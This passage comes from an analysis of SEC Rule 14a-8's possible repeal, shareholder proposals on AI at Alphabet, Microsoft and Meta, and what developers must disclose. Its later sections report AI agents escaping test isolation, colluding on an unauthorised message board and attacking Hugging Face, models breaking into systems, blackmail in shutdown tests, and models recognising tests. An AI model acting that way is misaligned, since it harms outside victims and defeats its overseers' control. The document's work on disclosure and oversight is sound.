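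Its best precedent is probably a 1990 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court struck down an SEC rule that barred stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights, holding that Section 14(a) was mainly about disclosure. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act provides further support. In it, Congress expressly let the SEC require companies to print shareholders' nominees for the board, which suggests that Congress thought such a requirement needed express authority.

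On the other side, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware upheld the shareholder proposal rule in *SEC v. Transamerica* (1947) and ordered the company to print proposals despite a bylaw that let management keep them off the ballot. In 1996 Congress told the SEC to study whether shareholders could get their proposals into proxy statements, without suggesting that the rule was unlawful. The SEC responds to this history by saying that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026).

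Defenders can also argue that the rule is about disclosure. In the late 1930s the SEC reasoned that a company misled its shareholders if it asked for their proxies without mentioning a proposal it knew would come up at the meeting, and Rule 14a-8 grew out of that reasoning. This is a good reason to require companies to describe proposals, but it does not explain why someone with $2,000 of shares may have 500 words printed at the company's expense when someone with $1,900 may not. A court could accept the disclosure argument and still strike down much of the current rule.

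#### State law and precatory proposals

The rule already defers to state law by letting a company exclude a proposal whose subject is improper under the law of the state where the company is incorporated. State courts have rarely addressed which subjects are proper, so the SEC's staff devised most of the answers. The SEC now argues that its rule has kept state law from developing. The SEC's critics can reply that it should therefore wait to repeal the rule until the states have acted. Ising, Mueller and colleagues, who advise companies, also expect in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* that states will have to fill the gap quickly.

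The largest uncertainty is whether Delaware law lets shareholders submit precatory proposals, which make requests that don't bind the company. Delaware's corporation statute allows "any other proper business" at an annual meeting but does not define the phrase. Atkins relied on an article by a Delaware lawyer, who argued that shareholders have no inherent right to submit requests because the statute puts the board in charge. Other scholars cite a section that gives shareholders powers incidental to their express ones, and argue that advising directors is incidental to electing and removing them. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how the Delaware Supreme Court would rule. The SEC can ask that court directly, as it did with another question in 2008.

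This uncertainty also weakens the SEC's case for repeal. If Delaware law does not allow precatory proposals, the present rule already lets Delaware companies exclude nearly all proposals. If Delaware law allows them, the rule helps shareholders use a right that the state gives them. Either way, the rule's treatment of precatory proposals does not override Delaware law. The SEC would reply that it should not be interpreting Delaware law, but it already stopped doing so when it ended the no-action letters.

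#### Costs, benefits and the main comments

The SEC also gives policy reasons for repeal. It says that companies now spend far more on proposals than it expected in 1942, that few proposals win a majority, and that shareholders use them as leverage to get concessions. It estimates that repeal would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. Alphabet's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was about a thousand times that annual saving.

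According to McRitchie, the Council of Institutional Investors, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and other investor groups objected in the comment file. He complains that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule, and cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond market movements. That research is weak evidence about requests for AI safety reports because it concerns matters such as takeover defences, which affect a share's price directly.

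The leverage that the SEC dislikes may be one of the rule's more useful effects for AI safety. Shareholders often withdraw a proposal after the company agrees to do part of what they want, and some of these agreements include a promise to publish information. But many of the agreements are private, so outsiders cannot always tell what a company promised or whether it followed through.

EIN Presswire's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* sets out milder changes that investors suggested before the SEC announced its plan. The staff could answer only disputed or important requests, or the SEC could keep the rule and leave disputes to the courts. The SEC rejected any modified version. McRitchie wants Congress either to cancel a repeal under the Congressional Review Act or to write a minimum right to submit proposals into the Exchange Act. He notes that even some supporters of repeal favour a federal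 statute. A statute would remove the doubt about the SEC's powers, but the president could veto either measure.

### State law and company bylaws

Without the rule, shareholders of Delaware companies such as Alphabet and Meta could still raise proper business at the annual meeting if they followed the company's advance notice bylaws, which set deadlines and require information about the shareholder. But the company would not have to print the proposal in its proxy statement, and few shareholders attend in person, so a proposal raised only from the floor would almost certainly lose.

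Shareholders can also propose binding changes to the bylaws. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that such changes may regulate how a board makes decisions but may not dictate the decisions. A bylaw banning the release of a model would almost certainly fail that test. A bylaw requiring the board to review safety test results before each release might pass, although no Delaware court has ruled on anything similar.

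Texas has gone further in limiting shareholders. Since 2025, it has let eligible companies require anyone submitting a proposal other than a nomination to have held $1 million of voting shares or 3% of the voting stock for six months, and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The $1 million minimum is 500 times the SEC's lowest dollar threshold, and few individuals could pay for the solicitation.

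Companies could write their own rules for printing proposals, as many have for proxy access, which lets large long-term shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's proxy card. Fewer than 1% of S&P 500 companies had proxy access in 2014, and 85% did by 2024. But much of that increase came from shareholder proposals under Rule 14a-8, and boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote.

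Microsoft has already agreed to apply the existing eligibility thresholds for another year, whatever the SEC does, as Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reported on 22 September. Microsoft said that this would provide "a clear and predictable process for the next proxy cycle". The agreement is with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative activist group, who had asked the company to preserve shareholders' proposal rights.

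The promise matters for AI because Microsoft is one of the few large developers without a controlling founder, so outside shareholders' votes count for more there. But the promise lasts only a year, and Microsoft's statement covers only who may submit a proposal, not which subjects Microsoft would accept or who would settle a dispute. An AI safety proposal would be most likely to fail on those last two questions. Chesser's group made the same request to Procter & Gamble, which opposed it, and to Oracle.

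### A shareholder's own campaign

Shareholders can also send out their own proxy materials. In 2024 the AFL-CIO and the United Mine Workers did this for five non-binding proposals at the coal producer Warrior Met Coal, submitted under the company's advance notice bylaws. Because they solicited holders of at least half the shares, Rule 14a-4 barred the company from using its general authority to vote other shareholders' proxies against the proposals. To collect votes on the proposals, the company had to print them on its own proxy card.

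The SEC's amendment would remove that pressure, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains. The company could leave the proposal off its proxy card, describe it briefly in the proxy statement and vote every returned proxy against it unless the shareholder had ticked a box to withhold that authority.

Suppose 1,000 shares vote on a request for a safety report. If the company prints the proposal, 400 vote for it and 600 against, so it gets 40%. If the company leaves it out, 300 of the 400 supporters use the shareholder's own card. The other 100 return the company's card, but only 40 of them tick the box that withholds their votes on the proposal. The company votes the remaining 660 shares against the proposal, which gets about 31% of the votes cast. The proposal loses nine points of support although nobody has changed their mind, and the shareholder also has to pay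 for a mailing.

The shareholder's one remaining advantage would be that she can list the company's board candidates on her card alongside her proposal, making hers the only card on which people can vote on everything. A company that feared losing many voters to her card might still print the proposal on its own card. But SEC staff have approved, with conditions, programmes in which small investors give standing instructions to vote as management recommends. She could not win those investors' votes unless they changed their instructions.

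Campaigning without collecting proxies is much cheaper. In October 2026, for example, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) urged Microsoft's shareholders to support a proposal about customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. The group filed its appeal with the SEC and told readers not to send it their proxy cards. It didn't need to collect them because the proposal was already on Microsoft's ballot. Without Rule 14a-8, such proposals might not be on the ballot.

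### Voting against directors and inspecting records

Shareholders will still elect the board if the SEC repeals the rule. Most large companies require a director to win a majority of the votes cast, so a campaign against the head of the committee that oversees AI could embarrass the board or even remove a director. Mondaq's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience And Takeaways For The 2027 Season* (2026) lists lower support for directors among the risks of excluding proposals in 2026.

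A vote against a director, though, does not show the board whether shareholders object to its safety policy, its pay or something else. Losing proposals would also weaken these votes, because Institutional Shareholder Services, one of the two main firms that advise large investors on voting, generally recommends opposing directors who ignore a proposal that won a majority. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' extra votes let them re-elect any director however other shareholders vote.

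Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing by its managers. This right also applies at private companies and does not depend on the SEC. Before 2025, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails. In March 2025, Delaware amended its statute to limit most inspections to a list of formal documents, including board minutes and the materials that directors received for their decisions. A court can order more only in limited circumstances, for example if the company has no minutes or the shareholder proves a compelling need.

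Under the amendment, it matters whether a safety finding reached the board. If an AI developer's directors approved a model's release after seeing a report that it had evaded its monitoring, a shareholder might obtain the report. If engineers discussed the finding only in emails and internal chats, she probably could not. She must also describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity, which is difficult if she does not know the problem exists. The company can require her to keep the records confidential, so she might learn what the directors knew but not be free to publish it.

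## What shareholder proposals on AI have asked for and won

Shareholders at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have voted on at least a dozen proposals about AI since 2023, and all of them failed. For AI safety, what the proposals asked for matters more than their defeat. They concerned misinformation, training data, privacy and governments' use of cloud services. None asked for the results of a developer's own tests of what its models could do or tended to do.

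### The proposals and the votes

Shareholder proposals on AI are recent. Alphabet's shareholders voted on 14 proposals in June 2023, and none of the titles listed on Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) page mentions AI. The closest was a request for disclosures about the company's algorithms, which won 17% of the votes. Six months later Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that campaigns on social issues, put a proposal on AI-generated misinformation to Microsoft's shareholders. It took similar proposals to Meta and Alphabet in 2024.

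The table gives votes in favour as a percentage of votes cast for or against, so it ignores abstentions.

| Meeting | Proponent | Request | Board's reply | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital | A yearly report on the risks of misinformation that its AI creates or spreads, and on how well its remedies work | Existing and planned reports are enough | About 21% |
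| Meta, May 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Much the same | Existing policies and reports are enough | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Much the same | Existing policies and reports are enough | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center | A report on the risks of using improperly obtained data in AI | Vote against | About 36% |
| Meta, May 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Much the same, every year | Vote against | 9.9% |
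| Microsoft, December 2025 | 60 investors | A report on how well its human rights checks work, including checks on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Vote against | Over 26% |
| Meta, May 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same as in 2025 | Risk reviews and privacy disclosures already cover it | 10.2% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Dana Investment Advisors and a co-filer | A published assessment of how Meta uses people's chatbot conversations to target advertising | Already disclosed, and users have controls | 6.6% |
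| Alphabet, June 2026 | Investors led by Zevin Asset Management | A report on how gaps in its data policies could help governments with surveillance, censorship and targeting | Existing safeguards and reports are enough | Rejected |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Pension plan of the United Church of Canada and others | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | The whole board already oversees AI | Rejected |
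| Alphabet, June 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | An outside assessment of what more it could do about false information from its AI | Existing tests, filters and reports are enough | Rejected |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same as at Meta | Data tracking and safety tests already cover it | Rejected |
| Microsoft, 8 December 2026 | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and 55 others | The same as in 2025 | Vote against | Not yet held |

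Meta's 2026 figures come from its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which listed companies must file after a shareholder vote. The 2025 figure comes from PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, part of a UN-backed investor network's database. Alphabet's shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals on the 2026 ballot, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

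The table leaves out proposals on narrower AI issues. Microsoft's 2024 ballot included one on the AI tools the company sells to oil and gas producers, and Meta's 2025 ballot included one on deepfakes, as Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary* notes.

The proponents differ in political outlook. The National Legal and Policy Center, which persuaded Microsoft to keep its eligibility rules for another year, is conservative, while the human rights proposals come mostly from religious orders and funds that invest on ethical grounds. In 2026 the Center sent Meta and Alphabet the same proposal, which asks each company for a yearly report on the risks to its business, and to "public welfare", from improper use of outside data in AI. The report would also explain what the company does about those risks and how it measures whether those steps work.

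The Alphabet proposal on government use attracted the most powerful supporters. Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that more than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion backed it, and that Norway's sovereign wealth fund also promised its votes. The proposal cites Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin said investors want to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology and whether it would step in if it found misuse.

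The group had less influence than the $1.15 trillion suggests. Its members together held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of a company worth roughly $4.4 trillion. They told Nolan they did not expect to win.

### What nobody asked for

Sorted by subject, the 13 proposals in the table leave a clear gap.

| Subject | Number of proposals | What a full answer would tell outsiders |
|---|---|---|
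| Training data and users' data | 5 | Where the data comes from and how the company protects it |
| Misinformation | 4 | How well the company's safeguards against false content work |
| Governments' and other customers' use of AI and cloud services | 3 | Whether the company can detect misuse and stop it |
| Oversight by the board | 1 | Which directors review AI risks |
| Dangerous capabilities | 0 | What harmful things a model can do |
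| Harmful tendencies (misalignment) | 0 | Whether a model deceives testers or exceeds its instructions |
| Results of safety evaluations | 0 | What the company's tests found |

No proposal on any of the last three subjects appears to have reached a vote at Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta in these years.

The misinformation proposals came closest to seeking disclosure of safety problems, because they concerned whether a safeguard works. Arjuna wanted companies to report how effective their remedies were, and a candid company might have published how often its filters let false content through. But the proposals were about what chatbots tell the public, so a company could have complied in full without mentioning that a model had broken out of a test environment.

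Even if these proposals had passed, companies could still have withheld test results. The National Legal and Policy Center's requests let the company omit "proprietary or legally privileged information", and the Vancity and Dana requests contain similar wording. A developer could describe almost any unpublished evaluation as proprietary. Proponents include the exception because a demand for trade secrets would put off other shareholders and give the company a reason to exclude the proposal.

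Nobody has asked about dangerous capabilities, for several possible reasons. Most regular proponents are pension funds, religious orders and campaign groups that have worked on privacy and human rights for years, and few employ anyone who could read a model evaluation. Companies might also exclude a proposal about testing as ordinary business. The main reason may be that shareholders write proposals from public information. The Vancity proposal cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information sources, in which Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. The government-use proposal cites newspaper reports about Project Nimbus. There was no comparable public evidence of break-ins by models until the summer of 2026.

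A shareholder can ask a company to report a category of incidents without knowing of any particular one. For example, she could request a yearly list of occasions on which a model entered systems without permission. The 2027 season is the first in which she could cite the break-ins of 2026 as support, but she would have little time to file. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) is dated 16 April and Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) is dated 24 April. Counting back 120 days from the anniversaries of those dates gives filing deadlines of about 17 December 2026 at Meta and 25 December at Alphabet.

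Microsoft's ballot for 8 December has no such proposal. Its four shareholder proposals cover climate disclosures, human rights due diligence, data operations in conflict regions, and separating the roles of chairman and chief executive, according to the German share-news article *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). By the same 120-day count, the deadline for submitting proposals fell around late June, before the public knew about the break-ins.

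### Dual-class shares and outside support

The percentages for Meta and Alphabet understate how many ordinary investors supported these proposals. Both companies have dual-class shares, which give founders ten votes for each Class B share and outside investors one vote for each Class A share. Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes at its annual meeting.

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 341.8 million of Meta's Class B shares, nearly all of them. They give him 60.8% of the total voting power, although he owns only about 13% of the company, according to the Illinois state treasurer, who sponsored one of the 2026 proposals. Any proposal Zuckerberg votes against fails, even if every other shareholder supports it.

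To estimate outside support, divide total support by the share of the votes that the founder does not hold:

outside support = total support ÷ (1 − founder's share of the votes)

The proposal about AI data received 10.2% of the vote at Meta in 2026. Zuckerberg controlled 60.8% of the vote, so this support was equal to 26% of the remaining 39.2%.

That is still too low, because 60.8% is Zuckerberg's share of all the votes that shareholders could have cast, and many other shareholders do not vote. Zuckerberg presumably cast all of his 3.42 billion votes, which would be 69% of the roughly 4.95 billion cast for or against this proposal. The other shareholders therefore cast 31% of the votes, and 10.2% divided by 0.31 is about 33%. corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, gets 32.9% by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from the votes against.

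| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Official result | Outside support, from Zuckerberg's share of all possible votes | Outside support, from his share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data | 10.2% | 26% | 33% |
| Assessment of chatbot data | 6.6% | 17% | 21% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 11% | 14% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 68% | 85% |

The calculation assumes that Zuckerberg followed his board's recommendation on every proposal. That is very likely, but Meta does not publish votes by share class. The Illinois treasurer's proposal asked Meta to publish them, and the board replied that shareholders could already judge the results from the ownership figures Meta discloses. By corpgov's figures, outside shareholders supported the request by about 65% to 35%, but it failed with 20% of the official vote.

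Excluding Zuckerberg's votes also changes how companies compare. The request about AI data officially won about 36% at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, and about 10% at Meta, but support at Meta was 33% without his votes. For Arjuna's misinformation proposals, the adjustment reverses the order. Even the cruder calculation puts outside support at Meta above 40% in 2024, about twice the 21% at Microsoft.

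Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold roughly 52% of the votes. At the 2026 meeting, 12.95 billion of a possible 14.18 billion votes were represented, so the founders had about 57% of the votes at the meeting. A proposal they opposed could have received at most about 43%. That limit applied to the government-use proposal, whatever the Norwegian fund and the Zevin group did.

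The estimate also depends on whose votes one excludes. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31% in 2026. Support rises to about 72% without the founders' votes, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts it at 96% without any Class B shares. Some early investors and insiders also own Class B shares, and they have as much reason as the founders to keep their extra votes. Proponents tend to quote the higher figure. A co-filer of the Microsoft proposal, for example, cites a vote at the software company Palantir in which 56% of "non-insider" investors supported a human rights assessment.

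Meta's board opposed a proposal for one vote per share again in 2026, even though its sponsor, NorthStar Asset Management, says 88% of outside shareholders backed it in 2025. Zuckerberg's shares also raised support for director John Elkann, who had attended only about 70% of his meetings the year before. Elkann won 82.7% of the official vote in 2026, but by corpgov's count he would have had 44.6% without those shares.

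Zuckerberg's votes can also keep a subject off future ballots. The request about AI data won 10.2% in its second vote at Meta, below Rule 14a-8's 15% threshold, so Meta can leave it off the 2027 ballot. The proposal won about a third of the outside votes, but it would have needed about 48% of them to reach 15% overall.

The sponsor of a proposal on safety evaluations would also need about 16% of outside votes at Meta to pass the 5% threshold after the first vote, and about 48% to pass the 15% threshold after the second. A sponsor could ask a wider range of questions at Microsoft, where reaching 15% of the total vote takes the support of roughly 15% of outside investors.

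If the SEC repeals the rule, proposals may get far less support than these figures show. At Alphabet's 2023 meeting, a shareholder raised a proposal that the company had not printed in its proxy statement. It received 8,959 votes in favour and 12.8 billion against.

### The boards' case against more reports

Boards nearly always reply that the company already publishes what the proponent wants, and that another report would cost money and give investors no new information. Alphabet made this argument against all four AI proposals in 2026. It pointed to its annual Responsible AI Progress Report, its model cards and technical reports, and its work with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. It also said that its testers had completed more than 350 red-team exercises on harmful content in 2025, and that Gemini 3 had undergone the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model.

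That argument has merit for dangerous capabilities. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is more than any of the 13 proposals would have required. An investor would learn more about what Gemini can do from its model card than from a report on misinformation.

The argument is weaker where the existing reports cover a different subject. Zevin's group asked how Alphabet oversees its government customers. Alphabet cited its Transparency Report, which since 2010 has counted governments' demands for user information and content removal. Those counts give investors very little information about how governments use the cloud services they buy.

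Boards also tend to cite the amount of testing instead of the results. A count of 350 exercises, for example, doesn't show how many serious failures they found. Meta's reply on AI data lists its risk reviews, privacy pages and membership of industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, but gives no measure of how well any of them work, although the proposal asked for one.

Alphabet argued that the whole board should oversee AI because AI affects the whole business. The proponents wanted a named committee with AI in its charter. They complained that in October 2025 Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its board committees' charters, five years after adding them. Alphabet replied that its new Risk and Compliance Committee covers AI risks "as needed", and that broad charters let committees adapt.

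This proposal might have done the most of the four to create evidence about safety, although it looks the dullest. A committee whose charter requires it to review AI risks would probably receive regular written reports on them, and formal board papers are the records that shareholders of a Delaware company can still most easily inspect. A committee that considers AI only when needed may leave fewer records. But a committee could satisfy the charter with a bland yearly briefing, so the benefit is uncertain.

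A company's reply to a proposal may matter legally, because the ban on misleading statements in proxy materials covers it. In its reply to the proposal on data, Alphabet said it operates an "authoritative, comprehensive, and auditable system of record" for all its AI assets, with detailed tracking of where data came from. An investor could check that factual claim against internal documents in a lawsuit, whereas the statement that Alphabet takes safety seriously is probably puffery. So even a proposal that loses badly can get a developer to commit itself in writing on a subject it could otherwise have avoided. Shareholders have not yet used proposals this way to obtain a statement about evaluation results.

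### What companies published afterwards

Companies rarely say why they published something, so it is hard to show that a vote caused a disclosure. Microsoft is the best case to check because it has published reports both after the negotiated withdrawal of a proposal and after contested votes.

In 2021 religious investors filed a proposal asking Microsoft to examine the human rights effects of its contracts with police, immigration authorities and other government bodies. That October Microsoft agreed to commission an independent assessment, and the investors withdrew the proposal before it reached a vote. The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the assessment, which covered cloud and AI services licensed to US law enforcement and immigration agencies. Microsoft later published it.

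The investors got a public document from an outside firm without having to win a vote, which is more than any of the defeated proposals achieved. But the document largely covered dangers the investors had already raised. Because it focused on US agencies, it also left out the Israeli military, the customer that caused Microsoft the most trouble a few years later.

Shareholders voted on Arjuna's misinformation proposal in December 2023, and Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024. Microsoft had already promised a yearly report of that kind in July 2023, as one of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. The vote may have encouraged Microsoft to say more about misinformation, though nobody outside the company can tell. The report mostly described how Microsoft reviews and tests its AI products, with less information about failures.

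The human rights due diligence proposal is the most useful case because Microsoft had missed a real problem. Its first review of how Israel's military used its technology did not identify misuse, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. In 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing surveillance data on Palestinians in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft then began a second review, which found that the military had used the company's cloud for mass surveillance data. Shareholders voted on the proposal in December 2025, and Microsoft published a summary of the review in June 2026.

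The proponents consider the summary inadequate because it does not explain how the reviewers worked or exactly what they found, including whether the military used the data to choose targets in Gaza. They also say it contains no acceptance of responsibility for the harm and no deadlines for the promised steps. They are campaigning for votes on 8 December, so they have an interest in finding fault, but investors can check these points against the summary.

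The order of events weakens the case that the proposal brought the problem to light. Journalists exposed it, and Microsoft confirmed it and promised to publish its findings, before shareholders voted. The proposal probably did give Microsoft more to lose by breaking its promise. Investors holding about $300 million of shares, up from $80 million the year before, filed the 2026 version, which complains that the summary discloses too little.

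Meta did not publish the report on AI data after the 2025 vote. A year later, its board again called the report unnecessary and cited privacy disclosures similar to those the proponents considered insufficient.

None of these shareholder proposals revealed a serious problem with an AI product that the public did not already know about. At best, a company under pressure gave its own account of a problem that somebody else had found. Such accounts have some value to safety researchers, because a company's confirmation is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak and can contain details that journalists missed. But they depend on somebody else finding the problem first.

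Microsoft employees may now find it harder to raise concerns. The proponents say employees had warned about the military contracts since 2024, before journalists and investors documented the same risks. In 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests over the war in Gaza. Bloomberg reported that the company had also asked the FBI for help tracking protests and had flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". Microsoft may have had ordinary disciplinary reasons for the dismissals, and protesting is not the same as reporting a problem. But the investors fear that employees will decide it is safer to keep quiet. Even a detailed report on due diligence would then contain fewer important warnings.

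## Private and newly listed developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

For most of the period covered by those votes, shareholders could not use Rule 14a-8 to submit proposals to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, because all three were private. The companies also filed no 10-Ks, so they had no risk factor disclosures to which the court rulings could apply. That changed in 2026 for Anthropic and for xAI, whose owner SpaceX went public. Comparing their prospectuses with what they had already published is the best available test of whether going public makes a developer say more about safety.

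### When a company has to start reporting

A company becomes a reporting company, which must file 10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks, if it lists its shares on a national exchange such as the Nasdaq, sells securities to the public under a registration statement, or has enough shareholders. Under the shareholder test, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of shares once 2,000 people, or 500 people who are not accredited investors, hold it "of record". Accredited investors are institutions and wealthy individuals whom the SEC presumes can look after themselves.

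The test does not depend on a company's revenue, its valuation or the amount it raises. The exemptions private companies use do not cap sales to accredited investors, so a developer can raise billions from a few dozen of them. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion before it sold any shares to the public, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Google and Broadcom alone agreed to buy notes worth $30 billion and $42 billion, respectively.

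The counting rules also keep the number of holders of record low. A special purpose vehicle (a fund that holds shares in one company) counts as one holder, unless the company uses such vehicles mainly to get around the rules, and shares from employee pay plans generally don't count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 funds invest directly in a developer, 5,000 people invest through 30 special purpose vehicles, and 6,000 employees own shares they received as pay. The developer would have only 430 holders of record, though more than 11,000 people have money at stake.

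The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind. Google passed it and went public in 2004, partly because it would have had to publish its accounts anyway. Congress raised the limit in 2012, which is one reason today's developers can stay private until they are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What binds OpenAI while it stays private

Rule 10b-5 covers OpenAI whenever the company or its employees sell its shares. If OpenAI told a fund buying the shares that its agents could not leave their test environment, when it knew that they had, the fund could sue. The SEC could also sue, as it did over the private shopping app Nate.

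The fund would find it harder to sue than an Alphabet shareholder would. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court also held that investors in a widely traded company can usually rely on a presumption that its share price reflects its public statements, so investors do not have to prove that they read those statements. A private company has no such price, so each investor must show that she relied on a particular statement, which makes class actions very difficult. Investors in private companies can bargain for information, but they normally receive it under a confidentiality agreement, so the public does not see it.

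California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to both private and listed developers. Since January 2026 it has required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer to evade its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks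 into a company's systems without hurting anyone may not count. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

### OpenAI in Microsoft's accounts

After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company. Microsoft uses the equity method of accounting, under which an investor records its share of another company's profit or loss in its own results. In the quarter ending September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Anyone could divide that figure by Microsoft's stake to estimate that OpenAI had lost about $10 billion in three months, a loss OpenAI had not announced.

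In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that Microsoft's commercial customers had contracted to pay it in future. A long halt in OpenAI's training could therefore affect Microsoft's sales of computing power, and Microsoft would have to consider whether that was a known uncertainty under Item 303.

Investors can learn about a private developer's finances from the filings of a listed shareholder, but they can learn very little about its safety problems this way. Suppose a dangerous test result forced OpenAI to postpone a model, at a cost of $2 billion, and that Microsoft owned a quarter of the company. Microsoft would record a loss of $500 million, a little over 1% of its $38 billion operating profit in the September 2025 quarter. It could reasonably treat that loss as immaterial and would not have to explain the cause to investors.

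Microsoft may not know the cause either. It gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, and its managers do not necessarily know what OpenAI's testers know. An investor who sued Microsoft under Rule 10b-5 over a hidden problem at OpenAI would need evidence that someone at Microsoft had heard about it.

### The Hugging Face report

OpenAI has publicly disclosed far more about its worst known incident than Microsoft could have in its filings. On 16 July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. On 26 August it published *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, alongside reports by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood.

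According to METR's report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored.

If OpenAI had been listed, the form with the shortest deadline would have been an 8-K under Item 1.05, which covers only cybersecurity incidents that endanger the filer's own systems or information. OpenAI's case for staying silent would have been weaker than Google's over the Gemini break-ins, because the agents had also defeated controls inside OpenAI's own test environment. If its managers had decided on 20 July that the incident was material, the 8-K would have been due on 24 July. It would have had to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it could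 have been as short as a paragraph.

The next regular report, the 10-Q for April to June, would have been due on 10 August. If its risk factors had warned only that agents "could" attack outsiders, they could have been challenged for presenting a past event as hypothetical. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the attack (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). A listed company would have to describe such a pause if it was reasonably likely to materially affect revenue.

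None of these forms would have required OpenAI to publish the number of agents, their messages or their apparent motives, or to let METR examine its records. OpenAI's voluntary report came 37 days after the discovery, later than an 8-K would have, but it contained much more.

The victims' behaviour explains the difference between these two cases better than whether the developer was listed, so the cases do not show that private companies volunteer what listed ones hide. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret. Google's victims said nothing, and Google stayed silent for seven weeks although its parent is listed. OpenAI also chose what to release and whom to invite, and nothing obliges it to do the same next time.

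### Anthropic's road to the public filing

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC on 1 June 2026. It announced only that it had submitted the draft and had not yet set the number of shares or the price. A company that uses this procedure must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares to investors. Anthropic published seven drafts on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later.

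Outsiders can therefore see how the text changed. The version that Reuters and the *Financial Times* saw in September had about 80 pages of risk factors out of 261, according to Eastern Eye. The public version had 93 out of 335. The lawyer who compared the drafts for The Legal 500 found that Anthropic had toned down several claims about its growth and replaced some flattering revenue measures with historical ones, which he attributed to comments from SEC staff. He describes edits about money and control but none about safety.

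The SEC normally releases its comment letters no earlier than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect. For Anthropic that should mean mid-December, when readers can check whether the staff asked any questions about how its models behave.

### What the prospectus added to the system cards

Anthropic has published a system card with each major model for years, so its earlier safety documents are a useful baseline. The table compares them with the prospectus on the same subjects. The prospectus entries come from press accounts of the September draft and the October filing.

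| Subject | Earlier safety publications | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one test (May 2025) | Models could resist shutdown or use blackmail |
| Recognising tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of one set of conversations (September 2025) | "Potential" awareness of tests limits safety assessment |
| Help with weapons | Without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers (June 2026) | Bad actors could use AI to build weapons |
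| Break-ins during tests | Disclosed from July 2026 | Four models, sessions of 10 to 34 hours, one case of administrator access |
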